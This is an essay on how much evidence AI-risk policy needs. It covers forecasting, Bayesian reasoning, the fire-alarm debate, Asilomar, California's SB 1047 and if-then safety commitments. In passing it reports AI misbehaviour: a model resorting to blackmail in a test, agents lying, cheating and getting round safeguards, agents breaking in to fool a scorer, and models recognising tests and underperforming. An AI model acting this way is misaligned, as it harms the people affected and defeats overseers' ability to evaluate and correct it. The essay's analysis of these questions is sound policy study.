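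They conclude that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the probability behind the proposal. They do not object to forecasts of test scores or economic effects, or to policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and this claim is also a forecast about an event without precedent.

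In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends assigning probabilities to unique events. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. One reason she gives is accountability, since others can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "serious risk". This is a good reason to publish forecasts about AI progress but a weak reason to publish forecasts of extinction, which nobody could score if they came true.

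### Theories that fit every outcome

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, demand a different kind of evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They were responding to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems goals alien to ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

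Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They want a theory that has some support and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. If the theory predicts only what a superintelligence will do, nobody can find out that it is wrong until someone builds one.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite observed behavior, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a Grok model that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare, human vices, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about a model's goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies wants to poison the office.

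The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from long experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such reference class for AI. Barnett and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent, because if everyday friendliness counts against the theory, then the theory does predict something about current systems. Their better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour in the theory's favour but hardly count good behaviour against it. Bad behaviour may well be more informative, since training pushes against it, but if it supports the theory, then good behaviour must be at least some evidence against it.

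The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, made it harder to dismiss harmful behaviour as rare, at least among agents under test. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and Barnett and colleagues had listed that kind of cheating among the most plausible risks.

Yudkowsky argues in his defence that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who can't predict the moves of a chess game can still be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. A comment under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from the institute where he and Soares work, gives a fair answer. Someone who predicts the climate of 2100 need not know tomorrow's weather, but should be able to say something about 2040 and 2070. Likewise, someone who expects the grandmaster to win can expect the beginner to be losing well before the end.

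### A forum dispute

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a stricter standard. For policy, it counts only studies that survive wide scrutiny and replication as evidence.

This standard excludes stories such as *AI 2027*, because a writer can always invent another story with a different ending. It also excludes predictive models built for one occasion, which the author compares to city politicians' forecasts for a new railway, optimistic or pessimistic depending on who wants the railway. Finally, it excludes evidence about one thing used as evidence about another, such as METR's time horizons when they are used to predict when AGI will arrive. The author supports AI research and general preparation for crises, but thinks drastic measures against AI need much better evidence.

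One commenter replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and often has no rigorous studies behind it either. He argued that a share that will return anywhere from 0 to 10% may well be a better investment than one that will very probably return 1 to 2%, even though its return is less certain. He also thought that evidence could fall well short of an excellent study without being worthless. The author answered that creationists, too, can call the complexity of life "limited evidence", so there has to be some minimum standard.

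Another reader made a more technical objection. Whoever picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck, which is known as the optimiser's curse. In the simplest case, where the options have no benefit on average, one can correct for this by multiplying each estimate by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the typical error of the estimate and τ is how much the true values typically vary. Under the reader's rule of thumb, an option with ten times the uncertainty should count for a hundredth as much. The formula gives nearly that discount when both errors are much larger than τ. With a τ of 1 and errors of 0.5 and 5, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.038, so the more uncertain option counts for about a twentieth as much. A speculative cause can therefore still rank above a proven one, but only if its estimated value is far higher.

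Some of the dispute was only about a word. The author read the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* as a claim that policy can do without evidence, but the passage is about limited evidence.

### Evidence as whatever changes a probability

In the ordinary sense of the word, evidence is whatever is more likely with a claim true than with it false, and its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities:

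odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if true / probability if false)

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and an observation that is twice as likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. A tested theory, a measured trend and a good analogy can all be evidence in this sense. Accepting only the technology itself as evidence would exclude all three, and nobody can meet that standard before the technology exists, as Frisch and Peierls could not have for the atomic bomb in 1940.

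The starting odds are harder to agree on. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years, that we can't be confident of surviving it, and that this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. A commenter objected that the chance for any given decade must be far below 1%, because there are so many decades in which it could happen. Another commenter assumed a 25% chance of AGI within a century, or about 2.5% per decade, then cut the figure for the next decade to a fifth of that, which still left 0.5%.

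The philosopher replied that a decade of surprising progress, in which many experts are worried, should not be treated as a typical decade. The first commenter cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Progress must have seemed fast to her, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer was a century away. The philosopher has the stronger argument, because he claimed only a small chance. If fast progress leads to the breakthrough one time in fifty, a 2% forecast is right even though most periods of fast progress will turn out as Lovelace's did.

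### When the absence of evidence counts

"There is no evidence of danger" can be reassuring or empty, depending on how likely a real danger was to show itself. Let *p* be the probability of danger before anyone looks, *s* the chance that a real danger would have produced a warning by now, and *f* the chance of a false alarm. There are two ways to see no warning. Either the danger is real and stayed hidden, with probability *p*(1 − *s*), or there is no danger and no false alarm, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Bayes' rule gives the share of the first in the total:

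probability of danger after no warning = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *p* is 20% and *f* is 1%, then out of 1,000 technologies like this one, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless, and 792 of the harmless ones produce no warning. If 90% of the dangerous ones produce a warning, 20 do not, and the probability that a technology with no warning is dangerous is 20/812, or about 2.5%. If only 10% produce a warning, 180 do not, and the probability is 180/972, or about 18.5%.

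| Chance that a real danger would have shown itself | Probability of danger after no warning | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 1% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows an unfalsifiable theory. A warning is equally likely whether or not the danger exists, so seeing or not seeing one does not change the probability of the danger.

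Much of the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares is about *s*, the probability that today's models would reveal alien goals if they had them. Years of mostly friendly chatbots are good news if *s* is high, but weak evidence if only a much more capable system would reveal such goals. There is some reason to think *s* is low, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature became more active before the misalignment test showed anything. But someone who chooses *s* after seeing the result can defend any theory, so each side should state its value for *s* beforehand.

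### Science as a court

Ajeya Cotra of METR takes a middle position in a 2026 essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. She compares science's rules of evidence to those of a court, which refuses to hear rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour may be evidence in the ordinary sense. Such rules slow science down, but they let people who start with very different opinions agree on some facts, and they don't depend on everyone being honest.

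In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth. By Cotra's count, a scientific consensus took about eighty more years, and the first report of the UN's climate panel took 94. His speculative argument was right, but the rules of science only partly explain the delay. In 1900 Knut Ångström published measurements that seemed to show that more carbon dioxide would make little difference, and scientists needed much better measurements to explain why his were misleading. Arrhenius himself expected the warming to be slow and welcome. His paper would have justified more research, but hardly a limit on coal.

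Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI, but she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her worries. She expects that governments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully if they relaxed their demand for scientific evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly criticizes some of the most vocal people on his own side in 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable.

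But Cotra also thinks these cautious rules have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers a little slower. When her colleagues tried to study newer tools, the experiment broke down because participants who were afraid of having to do their usual tasks without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on. Even if time horizons double only every 212 days, when a study that takes two years from design to replication is finished, the models it describes will have about an eleventh of the time horizon of current models.

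She hopes agreement can speed up too. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards, so they have something to test. Ten or fifteen years ago, they were still arguing about whether anyone would connect an AI agent to the internet.

### Can a strict standard warn in time?

Whether the Frisch–Peierls memorandum would have counted as evidence depends on which strict standard is applied. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates from a tested theory, so they could have accepted most of it. The forum post calls for studies that other researchers have checked, and the memorandum would have failed that test because it was a secret calculation by two men.

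AI has no such theory, so a strict standard of evidence allows a warning only if small harms come before large ones. Small harms did come before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs about six weeks ahead. The company failed to act on what its staff had observed directly, so better evidence would not necessarily have helped.

Barnett and colleagues expect this pattern to continue. They point out that there is a wide range of power between a powerless system and one that could take over the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle, so they expect developers to encounter problems while they can still correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the test that matters comes only once an AI is strong enough to take over, and that lessons from weaker systems may not apply. If they are right, the decisive evidence will come too late to use. Cheating has appeared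 in small forms for years, which favours Barnett and colleagues so far, but it can't show that every serious danger will first appear in a small form.

Critics who are strict about evidence can also come to accept more kinds of it. In 2026, AI as Normal Technology defended "open-world evaluations", in which an AI agent attempts one long, realistic task once and the experimenter describes what it did. The site conceded that such trials are not rigorous but considered them valuable if researchers follow new rules for running them.

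### What stops a permissive standard from admitting anything?

Predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Malthus on population, the computer failures expected in the year 2000, and Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The year 2000 is a doubtful example, since programmers had spent years repairing the software. Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts catastrophe can still be right.

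Defining evidence as a ratio excludes more than critics of the definition suppose. A writer could produce a vivid scenario of disaster just as easily if no disaster were coming, so the scenario's ratio is about one, and only the measurements and arguments behind it should change anyone's mind. Adding more analogies doesn't help either if they all make the same comparison. Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, raise a probability of 1% to 24%. Five versions of the same comparison with evolution count as only one piece of evidence and raise it to 2%.

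A crank can, however, claim a likelihood ratio of a hundred for each of his analogies. A government has no formula for proving him wrong, but it can ask what else he predicted. Cotra has recorded such predictions for 2026, including a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance that people lose control of AI for good.

A year in which nothing happens will barely test probabilities this low. A commenter under *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* noticed the same problem with a forecast of a 2% chance of AGI within ten years, since a decade without AGI would fit 0.002% just as well. He thought that even someone who had said 60% could still claim to have been right. But a decade without AGI would carry 1.3 bits of surprise under the 60% forecast, compared with 0.03 bits under the 2% forecast. Telling 2% from 0.002% would take a hundred or more such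 forecasts, on questions that resolve within a few years.

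## Whether to act before the evidence is in

A government has to decide how to respond to a possible danger before forecasters have settled whether its probability is 2% or 0.002%, and leaving things as they are is also a decision. It can reasonably act on a danger it thinks unlikely. People insure their houses although they expect no fire, because a premium is cheap compared with a house. The right decision depends on how likely the harm is, what a precaution costs, how well it works and whether there will be time to take it later.

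### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Planners could have laid out towns differently then, but they didn't know they would have reason to.

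Collingridge thought early predictions of a technology's social effects were too unreliable for governments to simply act earlier, so he advised them to prefer choices they could cheaply reverse. For example, a country unsure how much electricity it will need can build several small power stations one after another instead of a huge one that takes ten years.

The "evidence dilemma" is a recent version of Collingridge's problem. Collingridge worried that a technology would become too entrenched to change, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, worry more that AI changes faster than anyone can study it. The best systems improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to draft and pass. AI companies also already have some of the missing evidence. They know what data they used and what went wrong during development, but they have commercial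 reasons to keep much of this private, so waiting will not bring it out.

### What waiting costs

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Let *C* be the cost of acting now, *D* the harm if the danger is real and nobody acts in time, and *p* the probability that it is real. Let *q* be the probability that a real danger gives a clear warning early enough for people to act. If they wait and the danger is real, they pay *C* after a warning and *D* without one, so

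expected cost of waiting = *p* × (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*D*)

Suppose that acting costs 5, the harm would be 100 and the danger has a 10% chance of being real.

| Chance of a warning in time (*q*) | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 6% |

Acting now costs 5 in every row. Two people who agree that the danger has a 10% chance of being real should therefore choose differently if only one of them expects a warning. Many arguments about whether to regulate AI may be disagreements about how likely a warning is (*q*), even though they sound like disagreements about how likely the danger is to be real (*p*).

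The model's most doubtful assumption is that action always works. Suppose precautions prevent the harm only half the time, whether people take them early or late. With a *q* of 0.2, acting now costs 5 for the precaution plus 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 for the harm it fails to prevent, or 10 in total, while waiting costs 9.1. Acting now costs less only if precautions work at least 61% of the time. Early precautions may work less well than late ones, since people design them before they understand the danger, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

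Collingridge's point that late action costs more has little effect in this example. With a *q* of 0.9, the cost of late action would have to rise about ninefold before acting now became cheaper, because people pay it only if the danger turns out to be real. The model also assumes no false alarms, that everyone obeys a warning, and that the harm and the cost of precautions can be measured on the same scale. Many people would reject that last assumption for a danger such as human extinction.

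### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued, in effect, that *q* is low for advanced AI. He expected warning signs, but thought people would keep disagreeing about what they meant until it was too late to do much. He illustrated this with an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, in which they let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it. If students in groups had acted as they did alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups of three, but someone did in only three of eight groups. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

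Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He argues that no event before artificial general intelligence arrives will serve as such an alarm, because people can always reinterpret a milestone. When a computer masters a game that seemed to need intelligence, they can conclude that the game was easier than they had thought.

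Yudkowsky doesn't expect specialists to raise the alarm, and cites Fermi's and Wilbur Wright's poor forecasts of their own work. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms don't work like this. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even when an alarm rang. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been reluctant to leave their meals. She isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

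Grace thinks concern usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and someone gets up to look. Each person who speaks makes it less embarrassing for the next. *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons as dangers that prompted a lot of caution without a single moment when worrying about them became acceptable. Grace also questions whether it was the groups in the experiment who made the mistake. Nobody was in danger, so perhaps people are too nervous when alone and company corrects this.

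Events since 2017 fit both accounts to some extent. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has passed several milestones that people had proposed as alarms, without any general agreement that AGI was near. But AI safety received much more attention after ChatGPT's release, as Grace's account would suggest. Her examples don't show that concern builds fast enough, though, since concern about climate change took decades to build.

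Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to count on a clear warning, but it can't establish that acting is worthwhile. Even if *q* is zero, when a danger has a 1% chance of being real, the expected loss from waiting in the example is only 1, well below the loss of 5 from acting. A clear sign is also useless if nobody acts on it, and OpenAI failed to act on one before the break-in at Hugging Face. In practice, *q* therefore has to include the chance that someone with authority responds.

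### Precautions have risks too

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under uncertainty. Governments adopted a mild version at a United Nations conference in 1992. Their Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

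The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because they carry risks too. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator that demands years of extra tests for a new medicine protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

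This is a strong objection to a rule that places the burden of proof on one side, and it applies to AI, since a law that delayed a dangerous model might also delay a medicine that the model would have helped to find. But it doesn't defeat the Rio version, which only rejects one bad argument and already requires measures to be cost-effective. The Rio version doesn't specify which measures a government should take.

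Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thinks it can be sensible to guard against the worst outcome in those cases. But a large enough *D* can justify nearly anything. If the harm in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, a probability of 0.1% would be enough to favour acting now when *q* is 0.2. Someone who opposes the precaution can make the same argument by imagining a catastrophe that only the new technology could prevent.

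### Asilomar

In the 1970s, molecular biologists took precautions against an unproven danger, and loosened them when they knew more. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from this, but some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

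They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory with some care, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

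In the late 1970s, researchers tested the danger in a high-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

One can see these precautions as a success or a waste. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. The precautions did delay some research, by years rather than decades. But the decision wasn't necessarily wrong just because the danger proved small, since biologists in 1975 could not know the results of experiments that nobody had done.

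The decision was easier than the one about AI, partly because few laboratories could do the work and many depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The feared harm was also specific enough to test on mice, whereas no comparable experiment would settle whether a much more capable AI system would escape human control.

### California's veto

The AI dispute reached California's governor in 2024, after the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state's attorney general, and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent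 threats to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. More specifically, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. According to The Decoder, he said it ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, yet applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large one. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security.

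In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found Newsom's message hard to reconcile with the veto. He says the bill mainly required any company spending $100 million on a model to choose, publish and follow some safety protocols, which is close to what Newsom said he wanted. This understates the bill, which also included liability and a requirement that companies be able to shut their models down. But thezvi is right that Newsom's demand for evidence was vague, since Newsom didn't say what an analysis of AI's trajectory would have to show before he signed a bill.

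His complaint about size was more substantial. A threshold based on training cost is a rough guide to danger, and it has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering, and such a threshold doesn't count that extra computation. But the bill's opponents could not name a better measure that regulators were ready to use.

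### Rules that produce evidence

In a 2024 letter, several members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares such statements with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues present these lines and one from the letter without names, and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

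A call for more evidence sounds the same whether or not the evidence exists, so the comparison with tobacco proves less than it seems to. By 1965 researchers had published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted the link. Nobody has comparable studies of catastrophes caused by AI. The tobacco case doesn't show that the uncertainty about AI is false, but it does show that companies may exploit honest uncertainty, so a government should check who is asking for delay.

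Their argument is stronger on where evidence comes from. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, and outside researchers could not find it out. A company may even have reason not to investigate. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait a long time, because companies prefer not to collect it.

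They therefore distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what a company may do, from *process* rules, which govern how the company goes about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 goals include registering the largest models with the government, assessing their risks, letting outsiders test them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

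In the model, a process rule is a way to raise *q*. When *q* is 0.2, the best choice is to act now, at a cost of 5. If better information raised *q* to 0.9, waiting would cost only 1.45, so the information would be worth getting at any cost up to 3.55. A government would then have a third option, which is to adopt the rule and wait, and this could be the best of the three.

Critics can still object that the requirements may be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to meet the most burdensome ones. This answer is the weaker of their two, since a duty that is easy for a large company may be hard for a small one, and officials can feel reassured by a long set of risk assessments that contains little useful information. Their other answer, to the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws, is convincing. They reply that this would happen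 only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of having it.

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo. Casper and colleagues criticised the article for its vague proposals and for leaving out several authors' ties to AI companies. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a fuller version in *Science* that listed such ties. This time they acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used uncertainty to prevent regulation, and wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

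Much of what the *Science* group recommends also appears on Casper's list. The group wants developers to test models before release, companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments to track harm after release. It also wants legal protection for independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they test whether its safeguards can be evaded. Other recommendations would help even if AI added no danger, such as better computer security and checks on suppliers of biological materials. The group includes Narayanan, who rejects estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy. His participation suggests that people can agree on rules that produce evidence even when they disagree widely about what it will show.

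They still disagree about what to do if the danger is real and the evidence comes too late. The *Science* group wants governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This is a sensible way to judge a chatbot's advice on poisons, but it is harder to apply to loss of control over AI because no older technology provides a baseline.

### Commitments tied to a test

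Another approach is to agree on a response before knowing whether it will be needed. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes "if-then commitments," under which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer may release it only if a determined user could not get that advice from it, and must guard the weights against theft. Someone who thinks no model will ever have this capability can still accept the rule, because if they are right, the developer will have to do little more than test its models regularly.

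Such a commitment is like a fire alarm built in advance. It is useful only if the test detects the capability before the harm occurs, which is difficult when models can recognise tests and perform worse in them. Someone also has to make the company keep its word. Transformer favoured a law requiring companies to write and keep commitments but letting them choose the contents, on the grounds that nobody yet knew enough to set the details. It noted that SB 1047 would have done this.

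By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated such policies. OpenAI's policy, for instance, requires safeguards at its "High" level and, at its "Critical" level, a halt to further development until protections meet a stricter standard. Several developers applied their policies that year, adding protections before release because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues count this as precaution, since the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous. They also report that the policies rarely state how large a risk is acceptable, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

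Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops while its rivals go on, it loses a great deal and may prevent very little harm. In the model's terms, *C* is high and the action mostly doesn't work. But Anthropic could have made that argument when it first made the promise, and people who had counted on the pause learned that the company could withdraw it. The less demanding parts of the policy lasted better. Anthropic still commits to safeguards, and the new version adds regular public reports on risk. So a voluntary commitment seems more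 reliable when a company can keep it on its own without losing much. A promise to stop probably needs a law or an agreement that binds competitors too.

### The laws in force

Lawmakers have so far mostly chosen disclosure. Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Mondaq and WXXI News report that developers must register from November 2026. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

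The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice describes how they can comply and calls for outside evaluation in many cases. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to an analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A week before that date, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. According to the National Law Review, those rules will now apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

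The United States has no federal equivalent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor at each company. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the firms to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.
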